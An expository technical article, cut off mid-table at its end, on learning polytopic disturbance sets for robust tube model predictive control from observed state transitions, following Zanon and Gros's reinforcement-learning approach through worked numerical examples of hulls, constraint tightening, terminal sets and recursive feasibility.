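# Learning uncertainty sets for robust control from observed transitions

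## The control problem and the idea of set membership

Robust control is the design of controllers that keep a system within its limits for every disturbance in an assumed set. A boiler has a maximum pressure and a drone has walls around it, but no model of either predicts the next second exactly, so staying within these limits depends on the assumed set. An engineer can specify the set from experience or build it from operating data, by comparing each prediction with what then happened and requiring the set to contain every difference. The second method is a form of what control engineers call set membership. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (Zanon and Gros, 2019) builds it into a controller that keeps learning while it runs. The paper's model is simple and its set has flat sides, which makes it fairly easy to see where the approach works and where it fails.

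### States, actions and residuals

One of Zanon and Gros's two test systems is a simulated evaporator, a vessel that thickens a liquid by boiling part of it off. Its state s consists of the product's concentration and the pressure in the vessel. At each step, the controller chooses an action a, which consists of a steam pressure and a flow of cooling water. The concentration must stay at or above 25, and the vessel's pressure must stay between 40 and 80. The feed's concentration, flow and temperature vary at random, and so does the cooling water's temperature.

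Without disturbances, the cheapest steady operating point has a concentration exactly at the limit of 25. A plant running there violates the limit as soon as a disturbance pushes the concentration the wrong way. The controller therefore has to keep some distance from the limit, which raises the operating cost.

To decide how much, the controller needs a prediction. The nominal model supplies one, As + Ba + b, where A and B are matrices of fixed numbers and b is a fixed vector. Such a model is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. A transition is one observed triple: the state s, the action a and the next state s₊. Its residual is

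w = s₊ − (As + Ba + b),

the observed next state minus the predicted one.

The other test system is small enough to work by hand. Its state is a position p and a velocity v, both between −1 and 1. The model predicts p + 0.1v + 0.05a for the next position and v + 0.1a for the next velocity. If p = 0.80, v = 0.50 and a = −2, the predicted position is 0.80 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.75 and the predicted velocity is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. If the sensors then read 0.77 and 0.29, the residual is w = (0.02, −0.01). Some papers call this a noise sample or a disturbance sample, which is misleading unless the model is exactly right, because the residual also contains any model error.

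### Why the controller needs a set of residuals

Model predictive control (MPC) plans a sequence of actions over a finite horizon, applies the first, measures the new state and plans again. If the plan brings the predicted position exactly to the limit of 1.00, a residual of 0.02 puts the true position over the limit, at 1.02. The controller learns the residual only after acting, so it cannot correct for it in advance, but it can protect against every residual in an uncertainty set W. If W allows position errors of up to 0.05, the next predicted position must stay at or below 0.95 so that no residual in W can push the true position over the limit.

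The errors accumulate over several steps, though feedback offsets part of them. If every residual lies in W, the true path stays within a tube, a sequence of sets around the predicted path. Robust MPC shrinks the limits on the predicted path by the width of this tube, which is called constraint tightening. It is also designed for recursive feasibility, which means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step.

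W must be large enough to cover the real errors but small enough to leave the controller room to plan. In the position example, where the limits are −1 and 1, a W that allows errors of up to 1 in either direction leaves 0 as the only permissible prediction. If W allows larger errors, no prediction is permissible and the controller has no plan. If W allows errors of only 0.01, the controller may plan for 0.99, but a residual of 0.02, like the one in the worked transition, would then take the position to 1.01, past the limit. In *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe the same trade-off in general terms. Too large a set makes control over-conservative, while a set that fails to contain the true system may make it unsafe. Gao, Yan and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* that with a conservative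 W, a tube controller may have only a small region of states from which it can plan, or may find no plan.

Excess caution is the easier of these errors to notice, because it quickly leads to lost production or a solver that returns no solution. When the set is too small, the controller appears to perform well until a coverage failure, which is a new residual outside the set in use. Zanon and Gros point out that not every such residual leads to a violation, so the system may still stay within its limits, but the controller can no longer guarantee that it will.

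### Polytopes, hulls and supports

Tube methods require the set W as an input, but Razani (2026) argues in *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* that the standard works on tubes do not supply it for a learned model. Learning such a set first requires giving it a shape that a computer can store.

Zanon and Gros use a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a convex polygon. Its facet description is the list of inequalities Mw ≤ m, where each row of M and the matching entry of m define one flat side, or facet. For a square that allows errors of up to 0.05 in position and in velocity, the rows of M are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and every entry of m is 0.05. Multiplying M by the residual w = (0.02, −0.01) gives 0.02, −0.02, −0.01 and 0.01. None of these is above 0.05, so the residual lies inside the square.

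The vertex description lists the corners instead, here (0.05, 0.05) and its three mirror images. The choice of description makes little difference in the plane, but it matters more in ten dimensions, where a box has 20 facets and 1,024 vertices. Testing whether a point lies in the set takes little computation with facets, and adding a point is easy with vertices, so Zanon and Gros keep W as facets and the observed data as vertices.

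The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them. In the plane, it is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around pins at those points. The residual hull is the convex hull of all residuals observed so far. If the first three residuals are (0.02, −0.01), (−0.03, 0.02) and (0.01, 0.04), the hull is a triangle. A fourth residual at (0, 0.02) falls inside the triangle, so the hull stays the same.

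The support of a disturbance is the smallest closed set that contains it with probability one. An error spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05 has that interval as its support, but a normally distributed error has the whole real line, so no bounded W can cover it. In Zanon and Gros's two-state test, the support was a regular octagon, while W had only four facets.

A computer can check that W contains the residual hull, because the hull is computed from data, but safety requires W to contain the support, which nobody observes. In the lecture slides *RL and MPC*, Gros (2025) turns every observed triple into a constraint on the controller's parameters and acknowledges that no amount of data ensures coverage with probability one.

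Speaking of the residuals' "support" assumes that they come from one fixed distribution, whatever the state. Misspecification, where no parameter value makes the nominal model equal to the true system, undermines this assumption. Suppose a system has no disturbance and its next state is 0.9s + 0.1s² + a, while the nominal model predicts 0.9s + a. The residual is 0.1s², which is about 0.001 near s = 0.1 and 0.1 at s = 1. No affine model can reproduce the quadratic term. Transitions recorded near s = 0.1 therefore yield a tiny W that doesn't contain the residual at s = 1.

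The evaporator is one such case, because it is nonlinear and its nominal model is a linearization at one operating point. Zanon and Gros include the nonlinearity in w and accept some conservatism. This is common practice. In the survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), one disturbance term can represent process noise, nonlinear dynamics and inexact measurements. Razani also combines all the errors of a learned model into a single disturbance, but writes it as a function of state and action, which at least makes the dependence explicit.

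Many polytopes contain the same residuals. Zanon and Gros choose among them with reinforcement learning, which tunes the controller's parameters, including M and m, from the costs the system incurs in operation. Each update must keep every observed residual inside W.

### Where the idea came from

Set membership began as a way to estimate states. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) considered a linear system whose starting state, disturbances and measurement errors are unknown. They assumed only that these quantities lie in given sets, instead of assigning them probability distributions as was usual, and worked out which states are consistent with the measurements. They credited Hans Witsenhausen with the approach and Fred Schweppe with an earlier algorithm that encloses the possible states in an ellipsoid.

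Bertsekas and Rhodes's results depend on the kind of bound. If it limits the combined energy of all the unknown quantities, the set of possible states is exactly an ellipsoid, and its centre follows the same equations as the Kalman filter, the standard probabilistic estimator. If separate bounds hold at each instant, which they considered the more important case in practice, the exact set has no convenient description, so they used an ellipsoid that contains it. Zanon and Gros made a similar approximation half a century later when they enclosed an octagon in a four-sided shape.

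Fogel and Huang (1982), in *On the value of information in system identification*, turned to the unknown parameters of a model with bounded noise. Much of the later work was on efficient ways to update the set of possible parameters with each new measurement. Zanon and Gros cite the 1971 paper for the idea behind their condition, but their unknown is the set of disturbances, rather than a state or, in most of the paper, a model parameter.

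### Parameter sets and disturbance sets

This is where readers tend to go astray, and the vocabulary does not help. Li and colleagues use "uncertainty set" for a set of possible matrices A and B. In robust MPC the same words often mean W, a set of possible residuals. Both can come out of a single condition, which must hold for every observed transition:

M(s₊ − As − Ba − b) ≤ m.

If we fix M and m, which amounts to assuming a bound on the disturbance, and search for A, B and b, we get the parameter set, which contains all models consistent with the data and the bound. If we instead fix A, B and b and search for M and m, we get a disturbance set W that contains all the residuals of that one model.

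A system with a scalar state shows how differently the parameter set and the disturbance set behave. The system is s₊ = θs + w, with no action. For the parameter set, we assume that w lies between −0.1 and 0.1. For the disturbance set, we fix θ at 0.8 and take the smallest interval containing the residuals. We then observe three transitions, one at a time.

| Transition (s → s₊) | Parameter set: possible θ when w is within ±0.1 | Disturbance set: residual hull when θ = 0.8 |
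|---|---|---|
| 1 → 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.95 | the single point 0.05 |
| 2 → 1.64 | 0.77 to 0.87 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| −1 → −0.88 | 0.78 to 0.87 | −0.08 to 0.05 |

As data accumulate, the parameter set shrinks and the residual hull grows. A new transition can only rule out models, so each parameter set lies inside the one before it, as Yi, Lu and Yu (2026) note in *Achieving $\widetilde{O}(1/\epsilon)$ Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises*. A new residual can only stretch the hull. More data therefore means less uncertainty about the parameters, but a larger disturbance set does not mean more uncertainty about the disturbances. The early hull is small because few residuals have been observed, and the larger hull is based on more data.

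A bad assumption also affects the two sets differently. Suppose the assumed bound on w were 0.03 instead of 0.1. The first two transitions would confine θ to the range from 0.82 to 0.835, but the third would require θ to be at least 0.85, so the parameter set would be empty. An empty set shows that an assumption is wrong, although a bound that is only slightly too small may leave a nonempty set that excludes the true θ. Now suppose we fix θ at 0.5, a poor model. The residuals become 0.35, 0.64 and −0.38, and their hull runs from −0.38 to 0.64. This disturbance set is wide, but it contains all three residuals. No contradiction appears, because some disturbance set fits the data for any fixed model, however bad.

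Both uses appear in current work. *Adaptive Tube MPC* (2026) describes a controller that reduces the uncertainty about A and B at each step and falls back on a robust controller if the adapted planning problem has no solution. Such methods need a disturbance bound. Li and colleagues concede that a tight one can be hard to know in practice, and also study a version that learns a conservative bound from data. Gao and colleagues instead take A and B as given and learn the disturbance set, starting from a large polytope that they assume contains every possible disturbance. Their A and B are the true ones, so their residuals equal the disturbances. Zanon and Gros also hold the model fixed for most of their paper, but on the evaporator it is only an approximation, so the residuals there combine disturbance and model error.

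A disturbance set learned in this way raises three questions. How should one choose W when many polytopes contain the same residuals? How far can one trust the guarantee when the model is wrong and residuals from one region are a poor guide to those in another? And how should W change as data accumulate, given that the hull of the residuals never shrinks and a growing W may leave the controller with no feasible plan?

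## How a polytope is fitted around every observed residual

### From every possible next state to every recorded one

For each state s and action a, let S₊(s, a) be the set of all next states that could follow. The controller works with a predicted set,

Ŝ₊(s, a) = {As + Ba + b + w : Mw ≤ m},

which consists of the nominal prediction plus every residual in W. Ideally, Ŝ₊(s, a) contains S₊(s, a) for every s and a. Zanon and Gros call this the safe-design constraint, because it restricts the choice of the controller's parameters on grounds of safety.

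Since nobody knows S₊, Zanon and Gros substitute a condition on the recorded transitions: each observed next state must lie in the set predicted for it. In terms of residuals, this is the condition already given,

Mwₖ ≤ m for every recorded residual wₖ.

Each residual adds one inequality per facet, so four facets and 1,000 residuals give 4,000 inequalities. Each inequality is linear in the unknowns M and m. *Stability-Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using MPC* (2021) imposes the same condition on controllers that must also bring the system into a small set of states and keep it there.

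The sample version is far weaker than the ideal because it leaves out states and actions the system has never visited and disturbances that have not yet occurred. It also lets a facet pass exactly through a residual, with no margin for a slightly larger one. *Data-driven synthesis of Robust Invariant Sets and Controllers* (Mulagaleti, Bemporad and Zanon, 2021) adds a margin by keeping every residual some distance inside W. This distance depends on how far an unseen transition could lie from the nearest recorded one, which the user has to guess because, as the paper acknowledges, data cannot directly verify it.

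### What the computer has to store

Storing a transition takes 2n_s + n_a numbers, where n_s and n_a are the numbers of state and action components, but storing its residual takes only n_s. For the evaporator, which has two state components and two action components, this reduces each record from six numbers to two. Storing only the residuals requires using the same W for all states and actions, because a residual doesn't include the state and action that produced it.

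The computer can also delete most of the residuals. Because the inequalities Mw ≤ m are linear, they hold throughout the convex hull of the residuals if they hold at its vertices, so the other residuals add nothing to the condition. Each vertex must stay, because some polytope W contains all the other residuals but not that vertex, and deleting the vertex would admit this W. Zanon and Gros state as a theorem that, for a fixed nominal model, the vertices are the smallest part of the data that restricts M and m exactly as the whole record does.

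The theorem leaves the facet directions free. If the engineer fixes them in advance, far less data is enough. Row i of the condition then only requires mᵢ to be at least the largest value of Mᵢw over the residuals, so each facet needs only one number. For a box, these numbers are the largest and smallest values of each residual component.

The compression is lossless only with respect to this one condition. The vertices do not show how often large residuals occurred, or in which states, so they cannot be used to estimate a frequency or to fit a W that varies with the state. They are also useless once A or B changes, because computing the new residuals requires the original transitions. *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes* (2022) counts it as a limitation of the approach that the model must be linear and stay fixed to keep the computation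 manageable, so learning cannot improve the predictions. An engineer with disk space to spare would do well to archive the transitions and use the vertices only for the real-time computation.

### Testing whether a new residual lies in the hull

When a new residual ŵ arrives, the computer has to decide whether to keep it. Working out the facets of the hull for this purpose can be expensive. Zanon and Gros avoid it with a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, for which fast solvers exist. Let w₁, …, w_N be the stored residuals. The program looks for weights z₁, …, z_N that

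minimize z₁ + … + z_N, subject to z₁w₁ + … + z_N w_N = ŵ and every zᵢ ≥ 0.

If zero lies in the hull, then ŵ is in the hull exactly when the minimum, ζ, is at most 1. ζ is the factor by which the hull must be scaled about zero for its boundary to pass through ŵ. With a score of 0.5, the residual is halfway from zero to the boundary, and with a score of 2, it is twice as far from zero as the boundary is in that direction.

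If the four stored residuals are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), their hull is a diamond. A new residual (0.3, 0.4) is 0.3 times the first plus 0.4 times the second. No other choice of weights has a smaller sum, so the residual scores 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. It lies inside the diamond, so the computer discards it. The residual (0.6, 0.6) scores 1.2 and lies outside, so the computer stores it and the hull becomes a pentagon.

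Whether W must also change depends on its shape. If W is the box in which both components lie between −1 and 1, it already contains the residual (0.6, 0.6) and can stay as it is. If W is the diamond itself, the facet w₁ + w₂ ≤ 1 must move out to 1.2. A residual can therefore enlarge the hull without being a coverage failure, but every coverage failure enlarges the hull, because the hull lies inside W.

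Occasionally a new vertex makes an old one redundant. For example, a residual at (3, 0) would leave (1, 0) inside the hull, between (3, 0) and (−1, 0). The computer can find redundant vertices by running the same test on each stored residual against the others.

The assumption that the hull contains zero is easy to overlook, and violating it is dangerous because the computer can then discard a residual that it should keep. Suppose the stored residuals are (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), so that the hull is a triangle away from zero. The point (0.5, 0.5) is outside the triangle, but it equals one sixth of (2, 1) plus one sixth of (1, 2), so it scores 1/3 and would be discarded. Zanon and Gros consider the assumption mild, since standard methods of fitting a model ensure it. With least squares and a constant term, for example, the residuals on the fitting data average to zero, and an average always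 lies in the hull. Their evaporator model comes from a linearization instead, so the assumption needs to be checked separately there. Alternatively, the test can require the weights to sum to exactly 1 and check only whether a solution exists. This version is valid wherever the hull lies, but it returns no score.

Zanon and Gros also make a small error in writing that the program always has a solution as long as the residuals span the space. That would be true if the weights could be negative. With nonnegative weights, the residuals (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the plane and their hull contains zero, but no combination of them reaches (−1, 0). A solution always exists if zero lies in the interior of the hull, not on its edge. If the solver reports no solution, the residual is outside the hull.

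### Why W has fewer facets than the hull

The convex hull of the residuals lies inside every admissible W, so it tightens the limits no more than any other choice would. Zanon and Gros therefore regard it as the best set by both volume and control cost, but they don't use it because it has too many facets. In their two-state test, the hull had 28 facets and the W they used had four. The number of facets grows quickly with the dimension. In ten dimensions, residuals at plus and minus one along each axis have a hull with 20 vertices and 1,024 facets.

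The number of facets matters because the controller uses W many times. To tighten the constraints, it maximizes a linear function over W for each limit at each step of the plan. With six limits and a horizon of 20 steps, as in the two-state test, this means solving more than a hundred small linear programs whenever W changes. In the Matlab code of Zanon and Gros, even with few facets, the tightening took about twice as long as solving the planning problem. They add that a W with many facets also leads to many constraints on the end of the plan.

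This objection is weaker than it looks for the tightening alone, because a linear function reaches its maximum over a polytope at a vertex, and the vertices of the hull are already stored. The computer could evaluate the function at each of the 28 vertices and take the largest value, without computing any facets. Having few facets matters more when the tube is itself a polytope built by adding copies of W, since its description can then become very large. A fixed number of facets also keeps the size of the computation constant, whereas the number of vertices of the hull may grow without limit as data arrive.

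Once W has fewer facets than the hull, it has to include some points that the data do not require, and the designer must choose which ones. The data condition prevents W from being too small but not from being too large. If every entry of M and m is zero, for example, the condition holds trivially and W is the whole space. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (Chen, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) states two conditions that keep such a set bounded. It must have at least d + 1 facets in d dimensions (three sides in the plane), and every direction must be a nonnegative combination of the facets' outward normals.

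### The smallest set and the cheapest set

Set-membership methods usually pick the smallest set that fits the data. Zanon and Gros find this reasonable when the designer knows nothing about the control task. They argue that when the task is known, fitting one part of the set closely can be worthwhile even if the total volume increases.

The pentagon from the earlier example shows why. Its vertices are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and its area is 2.1. Compare two four-sided candidates for W:

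| Candidate for W | Area | Tightening of an upper limit on the first component | Tightening of an upper limit on the sum of both components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle: w₁ + w₂ from −1 to 1.2, w₁ − w₂ from −1 to 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Box: w₁ and w₂ each from −1 to 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The rectangle is barely larger than the pentagon, but one of its corners extends to (1.1, 0.1), where there are no data. If the only limit is on the first component, the box is the better choice despite having nearly twice the area, because it tightens that limit by 1.0, as little as the pentagon would. If the limit is on the sum, the rectangle is much better. These figures are for a single step. Over a longer plan, the dynamics and the feedback change the direction of each residual's effect before it reaches a limit, so W's extent in several directions matters, but its volume still does not enter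 the calculation.

Zanon and Gros therefore judge W by the closed-loop cost, which is the expected discounted sum of all future costs. Parameters are locally optimal for a task if no small change to them lowers this cost. Finding the best W in advance would require knowing the true system, so they use reinforcement learning to choose it.

Zanon and Gros use a constrained form of Q-learning, a standard technique for learning to predict future costs. The prediction is the optimal value of the planning problem. After each transition, the algorithm compares its earlier prediction with the cost just incurred plus the discounted prediction from the new state. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared difference. M and m affect the prediction because they determine the tightening, which affects the planned cost. Zanon and Gros calculate this effect by differentiating both the planning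 problem and the linear programs used to compute the tightening.

Ordinary Q-learning can choose any values that reduce the difference, including ones that exclude some of the data. The constrained version minimizes the same difference but requires Mw ≤ m at every vertex of the residual hull. The controller's parameters then move part of the way to the solution (one tenth in the two-state test). This partial step keeps all the data covered because the inequalities are linear in M and m, so if the old and proposed pairs both satisfy them, any weighted average of the two does too. In the two-state test, the final W fitted the hull most closely on the side that affected the active limit.

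It is less clear that the resulting W gives the lowest cost, because Q-learning adjusts the parameters to predict the cost accurately rather than to lower it. Zanon and Gros acknowledge that Q-learning will not, in general, find the best performance possible with a given number of facets. They would claim local optimality only for actor-critic methods that converge, since these adjust the parameters to lower the cost directly. Both of their simulations use Q-learning, so the learned set is adapted to the task but has not been proven to be the best possible with its number of facets.

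Mulagaleti and colleagues provide separate evidence that the tightest fit need not be the best for control. They simulated a mass on a nonlinear spring, recorded 1,000 samples and fixed the directions of W's facets. Choosing A, B and W to fit the data as tightly as possible gave facet offsets totaling 0.5816. They then chose the model and W together with the feedback and the controller's sets, rewarding a narrow tube and a large terminal set, the set of states in which every plan must end. The offsets rose slightly, to 0.5833, but the tube was narrower and the terminal set larger than when they kept the first model and optimized the rest. The example supports choosing the model and W together, which Zanon and Gros cannot do because they fix the model, but it does not isolate the effect of a larger W because the model changed too.

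Choosing W by cost also has a statistical drawback. Chen and colleagues study decisions made once, such as how to allocate a budget, and likewise learn the facets of a polytope of residuals by minimizing the worst-case loss. They warn that if the same data determine both the shape and the size of the set, the set will be too small. They therefore keep the learned facet directions and set the size again on fresh data. Zanon and Gros have no such second stage. The warning does not apply exactly to their method, because their W must contain every residual, whereas Chen and colleagues allow a chosen fraction to fall outside. But minimizing cost has a similar effect, since it pushes a facet against the data wherever extra room would raise the cost, which is often where the system operates near a limit.

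Requiring W to contain every residual makes it easier to compute, because the computer doesn't have to decide which residuals to leave out. When some may fall outside, the exact formulation of Chen and colleagues needs a yes-or-no variable for each data point, and the time to solve such a problem can grow exponentially with the amount of data.

### Scaling and shifting a known polytope

Gao and colleagues start with a large polytope, W₀ = {w : Vw ≤ 1}, where 1 is a vector of ones, and shrink it. They fix the matrix V instead of learning it, so the learned set has the same facet directions as W₀.

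Their earlier paper, *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023), allows a single scale for the whole polytope and a shift. If W₀ is a square, the learned set is always a smaller square, however elongated the cloud of residuals. The 2025 version gives each facet its own scale. It has three kinds of variables: a vector θ with one scale per facet, a number ρ that bounds all the scales, and a shift y. The learned set is

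W = {w : Vw ≤ θ + Vy},

and the linear program minimizes the sum of the entries of θ, plus ρ, subject to these constraints:

| Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Vwₖ ≤ θ + Vy for every recorded residual wₖ | W contains the data |
| Vy ≤ (1 − ρ)1 | The shift does not carry W outside W₀ |
| θ ≤ ρ1 | No scale exceeds ρ |
| Every entry of θ, and ρ itself, lies between 0 and 1 | W₀ can only shrink |

Gao and colleagues first write the shift as (1 − ρ)v, where v is a point in W₀. This makes the problem nonlinear because it multiplies two unknowns, ρ and v. Replacing the product with a single variable y removes the nonlinearity without changing the best solution.

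The objective is a proxy for volume, which is generally intractable to compute exactly for a polytope. In n dimensions, the volume of W is at most the volume of W₀ times the nth power of the largest scale. At the optimum, ρ equals the largest scale, so reducing ρ reduces this bound. Minimizing the sum of the scales also pulls in the other facets, which do not affect the bound. The objective has no term for the control task.

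Suppose W₀ is the square in which both components lie between −2 and 2, and the residuals range from −0.2 to 1 in the first component and from −0.4 to 0.4 in the second. A single scale must cover the wider range, which gives a square of side 1.2 and area 1.44. With separate scales, the program returns the rectangle that exactly bounds the data, with an area of 0.96.

The fit is not always this close, because ρ limits the shift as well as the scales, so a wide spread in one direction restricts the shift in all of them. For example, if the second component of the residuals covers the whole range from −2 to 2 while the first stays between 1.8 and 2, ρ must be 1. This forces the shift to zero, and W then includes every first component from 0 to 2. A simpler rule avoids this by placing the facet for each row Vᵢ at the largest value of Vᵢwₖ over the data. The resulting polytope contains all the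 residuals, stays inside W₀ and fits inside any other set with the same facet directions that contains the data. Computing it requires no optimization. If tightness is the only aim, the linear program has no advantage over taking these maxima.

The 2023 paper's single scale is looser, but it makes the tube easier to update than the separate scales or the maxima do. If W is a shrunken and shifted copy of W₀, a valid tube for W is a shrunken and shifted copy of the tube for W₀. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* therefore updates the tube with a short formula instead of rebuilding it from the new set.

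All of these programs assume that the residuals are known points. If A and B are uncertain, each transition is compatible with a set of candidate residuals. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (Modares, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the single-scale program to this case. The goal is the smallest shifted and scaled copy of a prior set that contains every candidate set. For each facet, the constraint uses the centre of a candidate set plus the set's reach towards that facet. If the first component of a residual is known only to be 0.5 ± 0.2, the right-hand facet has to lie at 0.7 or beyond. Uncertainty about the model therefore enlarges W even if the disturbances themselves are small.

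## What is proved if the set contains every future residual

The controller takes W as given, whichever method produces it. If every future residual lies in W and the planning problem has a solution at the start, the system is guaranteed to stay within its limits forever. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa proved this for linear systems with bounded disturbances in *Systems with persistent disturbances* (2001), before the idea of learning W with reinforcement learning appeared. Zanon and Gros cite them for the proof of their own version.

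### How far the true path can stray from the plan

Let xₖ and uₖ be the planned state and action k steps ahead, where x₀ is the measured state. The true state sₖ will deviate from the plan by eₖ = sₖ − xₖ. The tube calculation assumes that the controller responds to this deviation with a linear correction, so that the action is uₖ − Keₖ, where K is a fixed matrix of feedback gains. Subtracting the predicted next state from the true one gives

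eₖ₊₁ = Aeₖ − BKeₖ + wₖ = (A − BK)eₖ + wₖ.

The planned actions cancel, so the deviation doesn't depend on the plan, and the computer can work out the tube before it plans anything. If E is the set of possible deviations at one step, the set at the next step is

E₊ = (A − BK)E + W, starting from E = {0},

where adding two sets means adding every point of one to every point of the other.

The alternative is to check the limits separately for every sequence of disturbances. For a linear system, it is enough to check sequences made of W's corners, as Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl note in *MPC book 2nd edition 3rd printing*. But if W has four corners and the horizon is 20 steps, there are 4²⁰ such sequences, about a trillion.

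One of the textbook's examples is small enough to follow by hand. The system is s₊ = s + a + w, with a feedback gain of 0.5. A − BK is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the effect of each residual halves at every step. If |w| is at most 0.1, the deviation is at most 0.1 after one step, 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 after two and 0.025 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.175 after three. A limit of 1 on the true state becomes the following limits on the plan:

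| Steps ahead | Largest deviation, \|w\| ≤ 0.1 | Limit on the plan | Largest deviation, \|w\| ≤ 0.12 | Limit on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.825 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Many | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Widening W by 0.02 on each side thus means the plan must allow for 0.04 more deviation in the long run. Without feedback, the deviation would grow by 0.1 at every step and reach 1 after ten steps. However, the feedback uses some of the actuator's range. Correcting a deviation of 0.2 takes an action of 0.1, so if the actuator's limit is 1, the plan may use only 0.9.

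### The tightening as a sum of worst cases

In the general case, each limit has the form Cᵢs + Dᵢa + c̄ᵢ ≤ 0, where Cᵢ and Dᵢ are rows of numbers. Substituting the planned values plus their deviations adds the term (Cᵢ − DᵢK)eₖ to the left-hand side. The plan has to leave room for the largest value of this term, which is

dᵢ,ₖ = Σ max (Cᵢ − DᵢK)(A − BK)ʲw over w in W,

with the sum running from j = 0 to k − 1. These maxima are the small linear programs that the controller solves whenever W changes. They are independent, because the disturbance at one step places no restriction on the disturbance at another, so Zanon and Gros can solve them in parallel. In the scalar example they return 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on.

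Some controllers apply the long-run tightening at every step, which requires an infinite sum. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl stop after finitely many terms and scale the result up to cover the rest. In the scalar example, the first three terms add up to 0.175. The remaining terms repeat this pattern at one eighth of the size, then one sixty-fourth, and so on, so dividing 0.175 by 1 − 1/8 gives exactly 0.2. In higher dimensions the scaled sum is only an upper bound, and stopping early can make it too loose to use. For one two-state system in the textbook, the three-term bound is valid but rules out every prediction, so the controller cannot plan without a fourth term.

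Each step needs its own worst case. A companion paper, *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (Gros and Zanon, 2019), describes a construction that needs less computation. It follows one path per corner of W, with the same corner at every step. Gros and Zanon state that the hull of these paths contains every possible state. This is true of the scalar system with a gain of 0.5, but it fails with a gain of 1.5, where A − BK is −0.5. A constant disturbance of 0.1 then produces a deviation of 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 after two steps, whereas −0.1 followed by 0.1 produces 0.15. Maximizing each step's contribution separately and adding the results gives the correct 0.15.

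### The terminal set

The tightened limits apply only to the steps in the plan. A 20-step plan could respect all of them and still end with a drone just short of a wall, flying too fast to stop. The plan must therefore end in a terminal set, where a simple fixed controller can take over indefinitely. Zanon and Gros use the feedback a = −Ks and require the terminal set to be robustly invariant, meaning that a state in the set stays in the set under this feedback for every residual in W. Every state in the set must also respect the limits.

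In the scalar example with limits of −1 and 1, the feedback a = −0.5s takes any state in the interval from −1 to 1 to within 0.5 of zero, and the residual adds at most 0.1, so the whole interval is robustly invariant. The smallest robustly invariant set is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, which matches the long-run deviation in the table. If W contained errors larger than 0.5, the smallest such set would extend past the limits. No terminal set would exist for this gain, and the guarantee would be unavailable for any plan length.

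The algorithm for computing the largest terminal set starts with all states that satisfy the limits under the feedback. It removes those from which some sequence of residuals could break a limit one step later, then two steps later, and so on. If A − BK is stable and W is small enough relative to the limits, this stops after a finite number of rounds. Zanon and Gros use the same K here as in the tube, so they can reuse the tightenings they have already computed.

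The predicted final state needs a margin too, since the true state will deviate from it. The printed formula for this margin has one term for each round it took to compute the terminal set, but it should have one for each step of the plan. This is probably a notation error, but anyone who codes the formula as printed will get too small a margin whenever there are fewer rounds than steps.

Uncertainty about A and B makes the terminal set harder to obtain. *Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty* (2020) requires a single K that stabilizes every model in the assumed set and a terminal set invariant for all of them. For repeated tasks, *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) instead builds up the terminal set from one iteration to the next and uses set membership to narrow down the parameters.

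### Why there is always a next plan

A disturbance moves the system off its old plan. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl warn that a controller that replans from the measured state then loses recursive feasibility unless its designer modifies it. One such modification is to tighten the constraints more at later steps of the plan.

Suppose the scalar system is at 0.6 and the plan passes through 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825, the largest values the table permits. The planned actions are 0.3, −0.05 and −0.025. The controller applies 0.3, and the residual turns out to be 0.1, the worst case, so the true state is now 1.0, exactly at the limit. Subtracting half of the current deviation from the old plan from each remaining action repairs the plan. The next action becomes −0.05 − 0.05 = −0.10, which leads to 0.90, and the one after it becomes −0.025 − 0.025 = −0.05, which leads to 0.85. These are the largest values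 the table permits one and two steps ahead.

The old plan reserved a margin of 0.15 two steps ahead, with 0.05 for the remaining effect of the first residual and 0.1 for the second residual. The first residual has now occurred and used up its 0.05. This leaves 0.1, which is exactly the margin the new plan must reserve one step ahead.

The repaired plan is one step too short because the controller has already carried out its first step. The terminal feedback supplies the missing last action, and robust invariance ensures that the extended plan still ends in the terminal set. The extended plan may be poor, but it satisfies every constraint, so the solver has at least one solution and can search for a better one. The same argument applies at every later step.

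This construction is now routine. *Recursively feasible Data-driven Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with additive disturbances* (2022) calls it the "usual shifted candidate sequence". *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) extends it to nonlinear systems by showing that the difference between the predicted and actual next states always equals a disturbance the previous plan already accounted for.

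A controller can stay within the limits without finding a new plan at every step. In *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) let the controller fall back on its last successful plan, with the feedback corrections, whenever the solver finds no new one. When that plan runs out, a terminal controller takes over. Their terminal set therefore only has to be safe, and the planning problem may sometimes be infeasible.

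For the controller of Zanon and Gros, the proof uses these assumptions:

| Assumption | Its role in the proof | How an engineer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Every future residual lies in W | The true state never leaves the tube | No finite record can confirm it |
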